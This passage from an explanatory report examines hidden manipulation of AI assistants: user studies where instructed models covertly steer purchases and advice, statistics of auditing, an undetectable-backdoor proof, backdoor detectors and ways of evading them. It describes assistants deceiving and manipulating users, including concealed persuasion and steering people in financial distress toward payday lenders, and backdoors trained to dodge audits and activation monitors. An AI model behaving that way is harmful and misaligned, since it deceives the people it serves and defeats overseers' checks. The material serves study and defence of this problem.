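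| Router or reseller | Signed requests and replies, or an attested router | Tampering by the provider behind the router |
| Provider running a different model | Attestation that includes the hash of the weights | A fault already present in the genuine model |
| Weights in a running machine's memory | Monitoring of memory; attested isolation can prevent the change | An attack that breaks the isolation and avoids the monitoring |

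## Why users do not notice

Hashes, signatures and attestation all require somebody to examine a file or a machine. A business owner who asks a language model about accounting software sees only the answer, and a single answer is very weak evidence about whether anyone has tampered with the system.

### One answer and nothing to compare it with

The owner would learn most from seeing how the clean assistant would have answered the same question, but sees only the altered assistant's answer. Suppose again that a clean assistant recommends package A in 30 of 100 answers and the altered one in 45. The altered assistant is therefore 1.5 times as likely to recommend A. After one such recommendation, an owner who began with a 1% suspicion of tampering should raise it to about 1.5%, which nobody would act on.

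Asking again is of limited help, because uncompromised assistants also change their answers. Search Engine Land's *AI recommendation lists repeat less than 1% of the time* reports a test in which 600 volunteers ran 12 prompts nearly 3,000 times in total through ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI, and almost never got the same list of brands twice. Visible's *Most AI visibility tracking is misleading*, a newsletter article based on its author's own data, found that 100 repetitions of a question about business software produced about 44 brands, of which only about five appeared in at least 80% of the answers. It is therefore normal for the owner to get two different lists, and if package A is on both, it may be one of the few brands that nearly always appear.

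Users also cannot reliably detect steering by comparing answers with a colleague, because the steering may depend on who is asking. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026) cites research in which a model answered properly in most cases but subtly steered its advice when the user seemed vulnerable.

The text of a compromised answer contains few signs of the compromise. People often recognise a fraudulent email by its clumsy language, but when someone compromises an assistant, the model still writes the answers, as fluently as before. *LLMAdBench* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Tang and colleagues, in which 179 people used a chatbot with personalised advertisements inserted into its answers. They often failed to recognise the advertisements, and sometimes preferred the answers that did not disclose them.

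### Two thousand readers choose a book

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments that measured how far hidden steering changes people's choices and how many people notice it. The experiments were preregistered, with predictions and methods of analysis recorded in advance. The 2,012 participants, all regular e-book readers in the United States, each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles and expected to receive it. Some used a search page, while others talked to an assistant based on one of five leading models of the time, each from a different company, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

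The software randomly designated a fifth of the books it showed as sponsored, so without any influence people would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The search page put sponsored books at the top without explanation. One version of the assistant also showed them first but described every book neutrally, while three others tried to persuade people to choose them. One of the three had no instruction to hide the persuasion, one came with a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and one was instructed to hide it.

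Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Detection accuracy is the proportion of the named books that really were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who had noticed no bias. Approximately:

- detection accuracy = share who noticed a bias × accuracy of those who noticed

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed a bias | Accuracy of those who noticed | Detection accuracy |
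|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 10.7% | 37.6% | 3.6% |
| Assistant persuades | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% | 17.9% |
| Assistant persuades, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87.3% | 35.1% |
| Assistant persuades and hides its aim | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with an assistant did not by itself significantly change users' choices. Their choices changed when the assistant began to persuade them, and the change was similar in size with all five models.

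Most people did not notice the persuasion, but those who did usually knew which books it favoured. About 12% of those using the search page also reported a bias, but they identified the sponsored books hardly better than by guessing, so some people evidently suspect bias in any system. When the assistant hid its aim, the share reporting a bias was statistically indistinguishable from that 12%. Asking about bias may also have made some participants suspicious, so fewer people would probably notice in ordinary use.

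The models' descriptions help explain why the persuasion was hard to see. Outright false praise was rare. Without an instruction to hide their aim, the models almost always praised sponsored books more warmly than others, but the best predictors of a sponsored choice were the ways they described the alternatives, such as adding caveats or giving them a flat sentence. These are only correlations, because each model chose its own techniques. Someone who reads a lukewarm description of a good book can't tell that an assistant with no sponsored books to promote would have been more enthusiastic.

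The participants' own impressions also gave them no reason for suspicion. They rated the persuasive assistant 4.2 out of 5 for overall experience, compared with 3.8 for the search page, and were about equally confident that their book suited them whichever they used.

The labels helped people notice the promotion but had little visible effect on their choices. The 5.7-point fall was not statistically significant, though the margin of error includes a fall of 15 points. Even with the labels on screen, 60% of participants reported no bias. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the labels as information about the books and did not apply it to the assistant's advice. Some may also have felt that open promotion does not count as bias. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tests more direct disclosure, using an interface that exposes manipulation during the conversation.

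### Choices after the disclosure

Before explaining the experiment, the researchers let each participant keep the chosen book or exchange it for one dollar. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and offered the choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the group whose assistant did no more than show sponsored books first. It fell by 1.2 points in the search group, a drop that could be due to chance.

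Salvi and colleagues emphasise that most people stood by their choice, but the five points are a share of all participants, most of whom had already taken the dollar and had no book to give up. In the group whose assistant persuaded without hiding its aim, about 152 of 404 people had kept their book, and 26 of these gave it up after the disclosure. That is roughly one in six, compared with one in 13 in the search group.

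The researchers also take the similar rates before disclosure as a sign that the models had genuinely convinced people. Another explanation is that the steering did people very little harm. The assistant's search tool returned the five books that best matched each request, and the sponsored book was picked at random from those five, so a steered reader got a book about as suitable as the others. A business owner steered towards a poor accounting package would have more reason to regret the choice.

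### The cost of hiding

Telling the models to hide their aim lowered detection accuracy from 17.9% to 9.5%, but it also lowered the share of people who chose a sponsored book from 61.2% to 40.7%. The models hid their aim largely by favouring the sponsored books less. Their descriptions of sponsored books had been 67 words longer than those of other books, and this gap shrank to 29 words. They also nearly stopped describing the alternatives in noticeably flatter terms. Salvi and colleagues estimate that such changes in technique and wording account for over 90% of the lost effect.

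The open persuader redirected about 41 of every 100 choices beyond the 20% expected by chance, and the concealed one about 21. Concealment roughly halved both influence and detection. An open persuader would need about 2,400 conversations to redirect 1,000 choices, and a concealed one about 4,800. If detection accuracy is read as the share of customers who identify the promotion, about 430 would identify it in the open case and 460 in the concealed case.

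By this estimate, concealment helps an attacker who worries that one particular customer will notice, but it doesn't clearly help an attacker who needs a certain number of sales and worries that anyone will complain.

The two versions ran in separate experiments two weeks apart, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to one or the other. But both groups came from the same recruitment site and passed the same screening, and the difference in timing is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

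*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) found a similar tradeoff in models' replies. Open-source models with a sales goal pushed it in 54.1% of their replies, but in only 26.2% when told to keep it hidden. The size of the drop depended on the disguise. Models told to write like a caring friend still pushed the goal in 41.6% of replies, compared with 21.4% for models told to give plain facts in a neutral tone.

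The same paper suggests that concealed pushing leaves traces in the text. On one detection task, a program trained on open pushing scored 61.2% on concealed replies, where guessing would score 50%. A program trained on concealed replies scored 95.5%. Most users have never seen examples of concealed pushing identified as such, so they are closer to the position of the first program.

### Harmful advice that seemed helpful

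*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested advice that would hurt the person who followed it. The 233 participants discussed hypothetical problems with an assistant based on GPT-4o. About half considered purchases, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and the others considered emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend.

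Each problem came with one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that did not exist and a subscription whose fees would eventually exceed the buyer's budget. The harmful responses to emotional difficulties included withdrawing and blaming oneself. Participants rated the four options, talked to the assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

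One assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal to steer the participant towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as creating guilt or false urgency. The table shows the share of decisions that shifted towards a harmful option and the share of participants who mentioned a hidden influence afterwards.

| Assistant | Purchases: harmful shifts | Purchases: mentioned influence | Emotional: harmful shifts | Emotional: mentioned influence |
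|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 28.3% | 0% | 12.8% | 2.6% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 13.2% | 42.3% | 8.1% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 28.9% | 41.5% | 9.8% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for purchases with the first two assistants, which does not match the detailed results.)

The hidden goal accounts for about 33 points of the 61.4%, because the helpful assistant also produced harmful shifts in 28.3% of purchase decisions. A "harmful shift" includes moving from one harmful option to another, so not everyone counted had originally preferred the good option. The effect is still strikingly large, especially since adding the tactics to the hidden goal did not measurably increase it.

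Most participants called the manipulative assistants helpful. For purchases, 87% called the assistant helpful when it had only a hidden goal and 79% when it also had manipulative tactics, compared with 97.5% for the honest assistant.

Sabour and colleagues counted people who mentioned hidden motives in general comments without being asked about them, so others may have been suspicious but not written it down. Salvi and colleagues asked about hidden motives directly, which probably raised their count. Most people in both studies reported no suspicion.

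The groups were small, with about 40 people each. For purchases, five people mentioned an influence when the assistant had only a hidden goal, and 11 did when it also used tactics. That difference could be due to chance, but it fits the results from the book experiment, where more people also noticed the more conspicuous methods.

### Asking for a comparison table

A user who suspects nothing can still phrase a question in a way that makes steering harder. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, tested this on twelve models, using simulated users. Each model acted as an assistant for a travel site, with a system prompt that mentioned sponsorship by three airlines. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight at $1,200 to $1,500 and another at $500 to $700 on a comparable schedule. The researchers then added one of four short requests to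 the user's message and counted how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight:

| Added request | Ten open-weight models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as an independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Choose the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Make a neutral table of all flights, then choose the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

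Telling GPT-4o in the system prompt to serve only the customer reduced its sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while a user's request for a table reduced them to zero. This is strong evidence that an ordinary user can defeat a mild instruction from the operator.

The paper's title emphasizes the table, but the most effective request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight. On the open-weight models, that criterion worked nearly as well without a table. IBM's granite-4.0-micro still recommended the sponsored flight in 8% of trials.

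Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products offered to people in difficulty. In another test, the user described financial distress and the sponsors were payday lenders, which make small short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers argue that people in that position cannot shop around, so only safety training could help them, not better questions or comparison websites. They did not try the four requests in this test, so they have not shown that a table would fail.

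A table might also have helped the book buyers, because giving every book the same columns makes it harder to describe the alternatives flatly. However, the flight test was unusually favourable to this method, because the prompt already contained both flights and their prices, and one number was nearly enough to choose between them. An assistant asked about accounting packages would often choose which packages to list and supply the facts itself. It could leave out the best competitor, and the table would still look complete. The user also has to think of asking for a table, and the study did not test whether people do.

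### From instructed assistants to backdoors

In the book, advice and flight experiments, the assistants steered people because the researchers' instructions told them to or encouraged it. An altered system prompt works almost exactly the same way, so the results should carry over well to it. They should also carry over to a chat template that adds a hidden instruction to every conversation. They are less certain to carry over to a planted memory, because the assistant may not retrieve it or act on it.

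The results are harder to extend to preferences trained into the weights. Salvi and colleagues told their models to persuade, and the models argued for the sponsored books in several ways at once. A model with a planted preference might only mention one product more often or list it first. The closest comparison is the assistant that showed sponsored books first and described them neutrally. It moved choices by only a few points, and hardly anyone identified the promotion. A weak trained preference might therefore be even harder to notice than the persuasion in these experiments, but also much less effective.

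The manipulative assistants in these experiments pursued their goal throughout the session, whereas an assistant with a triggered backdoor would answer honestly most of the time. Its users would have fewer chances to notice anything wrong and many good answers to reassure them.

If the payload is a false statement, such as the wrong facts in the template experiment by Fogel and colleagues, a user can discover the error by looking it up. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to search the web for the books, and Sabour and colleagues used invented products without brand names, so participants had little opportunity to check. These experiments may therefore underestimate how often people would detect false facts. They are a better guide to how often people detect slanted emphasis, because every sentence may be true and looking it up would reveal no error.

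The participants also had only one session and little to lose. With repeated use, people might notice a pattern or might come to trust the assistant more, and Salvi and colleagues leave open which would happen. A business owner about to spend thousands on software would probably consult more sources than somebody choosing a free book. If the software proved unsuitable, the owner would probably blame the vendor or their own judgement long before suspecting that someone had altered the assistant.

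*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) describes the user study closest to a real backdoor. Software developers worked with a coding assistant that suggested insecure code, as a model trained on planted examples might. The poisoned assistant made them more likely to use vulnerable code, whatever their level of security expertise. Coding assistants have changed a great deal since 2023, but the result is a reason to doubt that expertise protects developers. A developer who could spot an insecure line in a security review may still accept it while concentrating on making the program work.

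## How testing can reveal a compromise, and where it fails

A user sees one answer at a time, but an auditor can ask the same kind of question thousands of times and count the results. An auditor who also has a clean reference (an unaltered copy of the system) can compare the two systems' answers to the same questions. If the auditor has the files for both copies, comparing their hashes is quicker. Counting answers is useful when the auditor cannot inspect the suspect system, such as when it runs on a reseller's server.

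### Counting recommendations

Suppose the clean assistant recommends package A in 20% of its answers about accounting software, and the auditor wants to detect a rise to 25%. Chance alone will make the two counts differ a little, so the auditor has to decide how much risk of error to accept. Researchers commonly choose a 5% significance level, at which two identical systems appear to differ in one test out of 20, and 80% power, at which the test catches a real rise of the chosen size four times out of five. Write p for the clean rate, q for the altered rate and r for the average of the two. The auditor then needs approximately this many answers from each system:

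- n = [1.96 × √(2r(1 − r)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (q − p)²

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detection. The formula gives about 1,100 answers from each system for a rise from 20% to 25%, and about 22 for a rise from 20% to 60%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, an attacker who halves the bias forces the auditor to collect about four times as many answers.

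A program can collect 1,100 answers quickly, so the harder problem is knowing what to ask about. An auditor who checks 100 types of product at the 5% level should expect about five false alarms from a clean system. To keep the overall risk of any false alarm near 5%, the auditor needs a stricter threshold for each type, which requires about 2,600 answers per type, or 260,000 from each system. The audit would still miss a bias in a type of product that nobody thought to include.

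### Waiting for a trigger

A backdoor changes the calculation because most questions do not activate it. Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 ordinary prompts. The probability that n prompts all miss it is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ, and the auditor wants this to be no more than 5%:

- n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

So an auditor needs about 30,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The auditor then has to spot one altered answer among 30,000. That may be easy if the payload is gibberish, but a sensible-looking recommendation would not stand out.

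Comparing average recommendation rates does not help either. If all the prompts concern accounting software and the trigger raises recommendations of package A from 20% to 100%, the overall rate rises only from 20% to 20.008%. Detecting this increase would take nearly 400 million answers from each system, according to the earlier formula.

A compromise is therefore easier for an auditor to detect when it affects many answers or changes them greatly, but a rare trigger can hide even a drastic change. A rare trigger usually also means that the attacker affects fewer answers, unless the targets are a group whose questions often contain the trigger and the auditor's test questions are unlike theirs.

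### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant backdoors that no feasible test will find. Their proof applies to classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and not to language models. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the firm guarantee approval of any application by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

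The formal definition involves three procedures:

- Train produces an honest classifier, h
- Backdoor produces an altered classifier, h′, and a secret key, k
- Activate takes an input x and the key k, and returns a very similar input x′ for which h′ gives the opposite decision

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h′ from h. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size, which excludes searches that would take longer than the age of the universe.

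In the black-box version, the auditor can submit inputs and see the decisions but cannot examine the classifier itself. This version works for any model. The altered classifier changes its decision only when the input carries a valid digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, an auditor without the signing key cannot find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ.

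The white-box version is much stronger, because the auditor also sees the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for certain models, including Random Fourier Features and simple neural networks with one hidden layer. The dishonest firm uses the correct training procedure and the bank's own data, but secretly chooses the numbers that should have been random. Detecting this would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Large language models have many layers and are trained differently, so the white-box proof does not cover them.

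Neither version protects a manipulation that visibly changes many ordinary answers. If an altered assistant recommends package A 25% of the time and the clean one does so 20% of the time, a program can ask each for 1,100 answers and compare the totals. That program is an efficient algorithm for distinguishing the two systems, so the manipulation does not meet the definition. Goldwasser and colleagues say that backdoored inputs must have "vanishing density" among ordinary ones, so people almost never produce them by chance. The theorem therefore does not support Pillar Security's description of a compromise as invisible and affecting every interaction, if "affects" means that the answers change.

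The theorem also does not show that every hidden trigger is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably fail the white-box test, because earlier researchers had found statistical traces of such data inside models. Most of the experiments in which researchers trained a behaviour into a language model used poisoned data, so a detector may find similar traces in those models.

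### Signs of a memorised answer

The detector that needs the least access uses only the probabilities a model assigns to the tokens it writes. These probabilities usually drop where several continuations are plausible. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, found no such drops when a backdoored model recites a planted sentence. The drops are absent because the sentence is repeated so often in training. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target sentence and trains for three rounds, that sentence appears 3,000 times and each clean example appears three times.

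ConfGuard counts consecutive tokens to which the model gave a probability above 99%. If there are more than ten in a row, it stops the answer and reports a suspected backdoor. The check added 0.02 seconds to an average response time of 5.42 seconds. Many commercial services provide these probabilities, so a customer's own software could run the check without the developer's cooperation.

The researchers tested three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using triggers that included rare words, a sentence structure and writing styles such as Shakespeare's. Averaged over the triggers, ConfGuard caught between 94% and 99.8% of the planted outputs, depending on the model and dataset, and wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 18.6% of clean prompts. The false alarms matter most when triggers are rare. If one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, even the lowest of these false-alarm rates would produce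 about 140 false alarms for every planted output caught.

In these tests the payload was always a fixed piece of text, such as a web link or a command. ConfGuard may miss a model trained to recommend one accounting package, because the model would word each recommendation differently and so need not produce the long run of near-certain tokens that ConfGuard detects.

### Searching the model file

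Microsoft's scanner uses the same tendency to memorise, but it looks for the trigger rather than the payload. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (*The Trigger in the Haystack*, 2026) designed it for someone who has downloaded a model and knows nothing about a possible attack. It needs only the model files and does no training.

The scanner first gives the model the markers that normally come just before a user's message, with no message after them. Models often respond by reproducing examples from their training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words, then searches the outputs for recurring fragments. In an experiment with 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, the training examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

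The next step is to test which fragments behave like triggers. The scanner places each fragment in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three signs:

- The model processes the fragment almost separately from the rest of the prompt. This shows in its attention, the calculation that determines how much each token influences the others.
- The model becomes more certain about what to write, because the backdoor restricts it to a narrower range of answers.
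- The answers differ sharply from those it gives without the fragment.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million weights, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to partial triggers, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear relation between this sensitivity and model size.

They report that the scanner recovered working triggers in a range of models. The harder test used a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, and that code varies between requests. In this test, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft describes the false positive rate as low.

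Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for checking open-weight models in large numbers. The scanner depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples, so it will find nothing if the weights are clean and the only alteration is a hidden instruction in the chat template. It may also miss triggers that depend on context, or that the attacker has trained the model to recognise only in their exact form.

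### Comparing a suspect with a trained copy

Another method looks for unusual calculations, whether or not the model has memorised anything. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) compares activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates at each layer while processing a prompt. The auditor needs the suspect model's files and a second model, called the anchor, that is presumed clean. The anchor can come from a different model family, so the auditor does not need an untampered copy of the suspect.

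Two different models have different activations even on harmless prompts. The auditor therefore first trains the anchor to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include a rare trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal calculations but not the hidden ones. The auditor then gives both models a wider collection of prompts and scores each prompt x:

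- score(x) = the distance between the two models' activations on x, added up over all layers

A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the anchor had no chance to learn. Prompts close to the trigger also tend to score highly. One test model had a backdoor that activated when people expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter and expressions of obsession with other fictional series both scored highly, although neither activated the backdoor. An auditor who saw those two subjects near the top of the list could guess which prompts to try next.

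The researchers tested eight backdoored models, using 518 groups of ten prompts each. Ranking scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The actual triggers stood out far more clearly when the researchers supplied them, but a real auditor would not have them. The researchers also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers among the 518, assuming that any large collection of prompts would contain something similar.

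These scores do not give a false-alarm rate. Some subjects will score highest even if the model is clean, so somebody has to investigate them and decide whether anything is wrong.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own method by training the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. They conclude that the signal cannot be suppressed without weakening the backdoor. But in one version the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, while the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st of 518. An attacker who wants to influence many buyers might accept that success rate. The backdoor in the evasive version also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which would increase the risk of discovery.

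The method has trouble with triggers that have no related subject, such as an arbitrary string of letters, because no nearby prompt reveals them. Microsoft's scanner is better suited to those triggers, but when Haselhorst and colleagues ran it on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence of memorised examples. An auditor with the model files therefore has good reason to use both methods.

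### Training a model to name its trigger

In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to make backdoored models report their own triggers. Simply asking the models did not work, because a model that has learned that a trigger leads to a behaviour usually cannot reason backwards from the behaviour to the trigger. This weakness is called the reversal curse.

The researchers first trained each model to predict prompts from responses by swapping the questions and answers in its original data. This had almost no effect by itself. They then repeatedly asked the model to propose a trigger, attached each proposal to ten test prompts, and rewarded the model based on how often the proposal caused the unwanted behaviour. Proposals that worked earned a larger reward if they were short.

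In four of the five backdoors tested, guesses at the trigger improved abruptly. For example, a model trained to drop its safety rules after a certain word went from useless guesses to high rewards within about 20 training steps. Before training, the average overlap between the best of five guesses and the true trigger was at most 0.008, where 1.00 is an exact match. After training, it was between 0.54 and 1.00.

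The defender can then use the recovered triggers to screen incoming prompts. When set to wrongly flag 5% of clean prompts, this screening caught 80% to 100% of triggered ones. Retraining the models to ignore the recovered triggers reduced the attacks' success rate to about 5% or less.

An auditor using this method needs a lot of information, including the weights, the poisoned training data and the effect of the attack. A developer who suspects that someone has tampered with its data might have all of these, but a customer would not. The effect is also harder to identify for a commercial bias than for a broken safety rule, because the auditor would have to know which accounting package the attacker favours in order to reward the right proposals.

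A phrase can produce bad behaviour without having been planted as a trigger. The model that wrote insecure code proposed many natural phrases that led to vulnerable programs, though nobody had planted them. These phrases might matter as much as the backdoor in ordinary use, but they would be misleading evidence of sabotage.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Models tested | Detection | False alarms |
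|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfGuard | Probability of each chosen token | Three models, 7 to 8 billion weights | 94% to 99.8% of planted outputs | 1.4% to 18.6% of clean prompts |
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | Open-weight models, including some of 270 million to 8 billion weights | Most of six models that wrote insecure code | Low, according to Microsoft |
| Comparison of activations | Model files and a clean anchor model | Eight backdoored models, roughly 7 to 9 billion weights | Ranking score of 0.40 to 0.85; chance gives 0.16 to 0.31 | Ranking only |
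| Training a model to name its trigger | Weights, poisoned data and the attack's effect | Five backdoored models, 7 to 8 billion weights | 80% to 100% of triggered prompts | Set at 5% of clean prompts |

The percentages in the last column are for clean prompts given to poisoned models. Someone deciding whether to remove a model from a public website would instead want to know how often the method flags a clean model as poisoned.

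All four methods would probably miss a constant bias towards one accounting package, because it has no trigger to recover and its wording can vary from answer to answer. Haselhorst and colleagues explicitly exclude such behaviour because the anchor would learn it from the ordinary prompts. Counting recommendations remains the more promising test for it.

### Watching a model in use

An auditor who looks for a trigger before release has to guess what attackers or users will type. A monitor that runs while people use the model doesn't have to guess, because it examines every prompt they send, including the rare ones that contain the trigger.

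Researchers have built such monitors from linear probes, simple formulas that combine a model's activations into a single score. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when backdoored models were about to misbehave, with a reported AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Some of the probes worked even though their training examples gave no information about the trigger. The paper also warns that an attacker who knows about a probe could train a backdoor to evade it.

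A probe with a high AUROC may score nearly all triggered prompts above nearly all clean ones and still produce many more false alarms than real detections when only one prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger.

Testers may also be able to detect a trigger without being able to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion weights in which fixed triggers caused a switch from English to French or German. It used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break activations down into more specific features. Some features separated triggered from clean prompts almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the language. Removing certain other features could suppress the switch. An operator might therefore detect a trigger reliably and still need to block the whole answer, because switching off the feature that detects the trigger would not stop the behaviour.

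### Audits that look for a hidden objective

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues tested teams of auditors instead of a single detector. One group trained models with hidden objectives, and other groups with different levels of access tried to discover them. Methods that examined the models' internals with sparse autoencoders could recover the objectives, but asking the models directly never worked under realistic conditions.

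Black-box audits have also missed narrow hidden loyalties. In the same research, checking the training data worked better. A language model rated how concerning samples of the data were, and it identified poisoned examples even when they made up a small share, though less precisely as that share fell. Lamerton and Roger also cite Casper and colleagues, who argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

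These results fit the calculations for rare triggers. An auditor who can only ask the model questions has to find the right one, while an auditor with access to the data or the weights can also search those. Black-box audits can still find a broad bias. Banerjee and Aarne nevertheless consider model auditing as a whole significantly underdeveloped.

### Auditing a model without a clean reference

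Most people use assistants whose weights are secret, so outside auditors can't apply Microsoft's scanner or compare activations. They also have no clean copy of the model to use as a baseline, so they can't tell whether a 25% recommendation rate is too high.

An auditor can use a different system as a substitute reference, but each option has a weakness. Earlier answers from the same assistant can show that it recommended package A more often after an update, but the cause could be tampering or new training data that reflects an improvement in the product. Rival assistants can also serve as a reference, with the same limits as in the DeepSeek-R1 case. Wu and colleagues audited resellers against the developer's official service. That comparison exposes a dishonest reseller, but it would miss a fault in the official model because both services would share it.

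An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can sometimes use the assistant's own answers as the reference. The auditor asks pairs of questions that are identical except for one detail, such as whether the buyer runs a charity. If package A appears in 20% of the answers without that detail and 60% with it, about 22 answers of each kind will usually reveal the difference. CrowdStrike used this approach when it varied the irrelevant details in its programming requests. The comparison doesn't require access to the weights, but the auditor has to think of the right detail. It also cannot reveal a bias that is always on, because that bias would affect both versions equally.

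A difference between the two versions may also be legitimate, since charities can have different accounting needs and an uncompromised assistant could reasonably change its recommendation. The auditor would have to check whether package A suits charities better, which requires expertise in accounting software that no statistical test can replace.

### Test models and real attacks

Researchers measure detection rates on backdoors that they or other researchers planted, because they need to know the right answer. These test cases may therefore be easier to detect than real attacks. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that their backdoors may be easier to find than a determined attacker's.

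A detector's success can depend heavily on the type of backdoor. Shen and colleagues tried BEAT, an existing detector, on their five poisoned models, again allowing false alarms on 5% of clean prompts. It caught every triggered prompt in the model with the simple safety backdoor and 90% in a model that produced gibberish, but at most 1.5% in each of the other three. A company that had tested BEAT on only the first model would have greatly overestimated its protection.

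Many experiments use a short, fixed trigger, and some use a payload that is always the same sentence. *Lethe* (2025), a study of how to remove backdoors, lists harder cases, including attacks that require two or more triggers at once or spread them over several turns of a conversation. If the trigger is a topic or writing style, a scanner has no fixed phrase to recover.

Haselhorst and colleagues came closest to testing real products by examining two publicly released Chinese models for censorship of political subjects. The signal was weaker than in any of the deliberately backdoored models. For DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight model, politically sensitive prompts were barely distinguishable from ordinary ones. This could mean that the method works less well outside the laboratory or that there was little censorship to find.

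These detection experiments are also limited by model size. Nearly all the models had fewer than 10 billion weights, and Haselhorst and colleagues say they have no evidence about much larger models or those that write out long chains of reasoning. Their method also needs more computation for larger models, because each audit involves training another complete model.

Separating the people who plant backdoors from those who build detectors can help narrow these gaps. Banerjee and Aarne recommend exercises, led by the US government, in which private security companies try to poison the most advanced models. If the auditors did not know in advance which models had been altered, the exercises could measure how many compromises the auditors miss and how often they wrongly flag a clean model.

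## What hidden manipulation does to trust

A business owner who never learns that somebody has altered an assistant has no reason to trust it less. Pillar Security's claim that hidden tampering "fundamentally undermines user trust" is therefore puzzling. Trust falls when people discover or begin to suspect a compromise, and by then it is no longer completely hidden.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

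Trust is what users believe about a system, for example that its advice is competent and honest. Reliance is how much they act on its answers. Trustworthiness is whether the system's answers deserve to be believed. A compromise reduces trustworthiness immediately but may leave trust and reliance unchanged, and therefore misplaced.

People can trust an assistant without relying on it much. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 people rated AI assistants in general on a seven-point scale before talking to one. About 81% rated assistants above the midpoint on giving useful and competent advice, but only 31% rated themselves above it on being comfortable acting on that advice without checking it. A business owner might believe everything an assistant says about accounting software and still read reviews before buying.

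High trust also makes users less likely to discover manipulation. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that some users overlooked manipulative behaviour because they trusted the model and doubted their own judgement. One participant said that an intrusive personal question had "crossed a line", but still did not call it manipulative. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, participants trusted a language model more than a human who followed the same instructions. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was a model, 20 of 22 participants correctly identified which, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. They had evidently noticed some differences, but made sense of them only after learning that one partner was a model.

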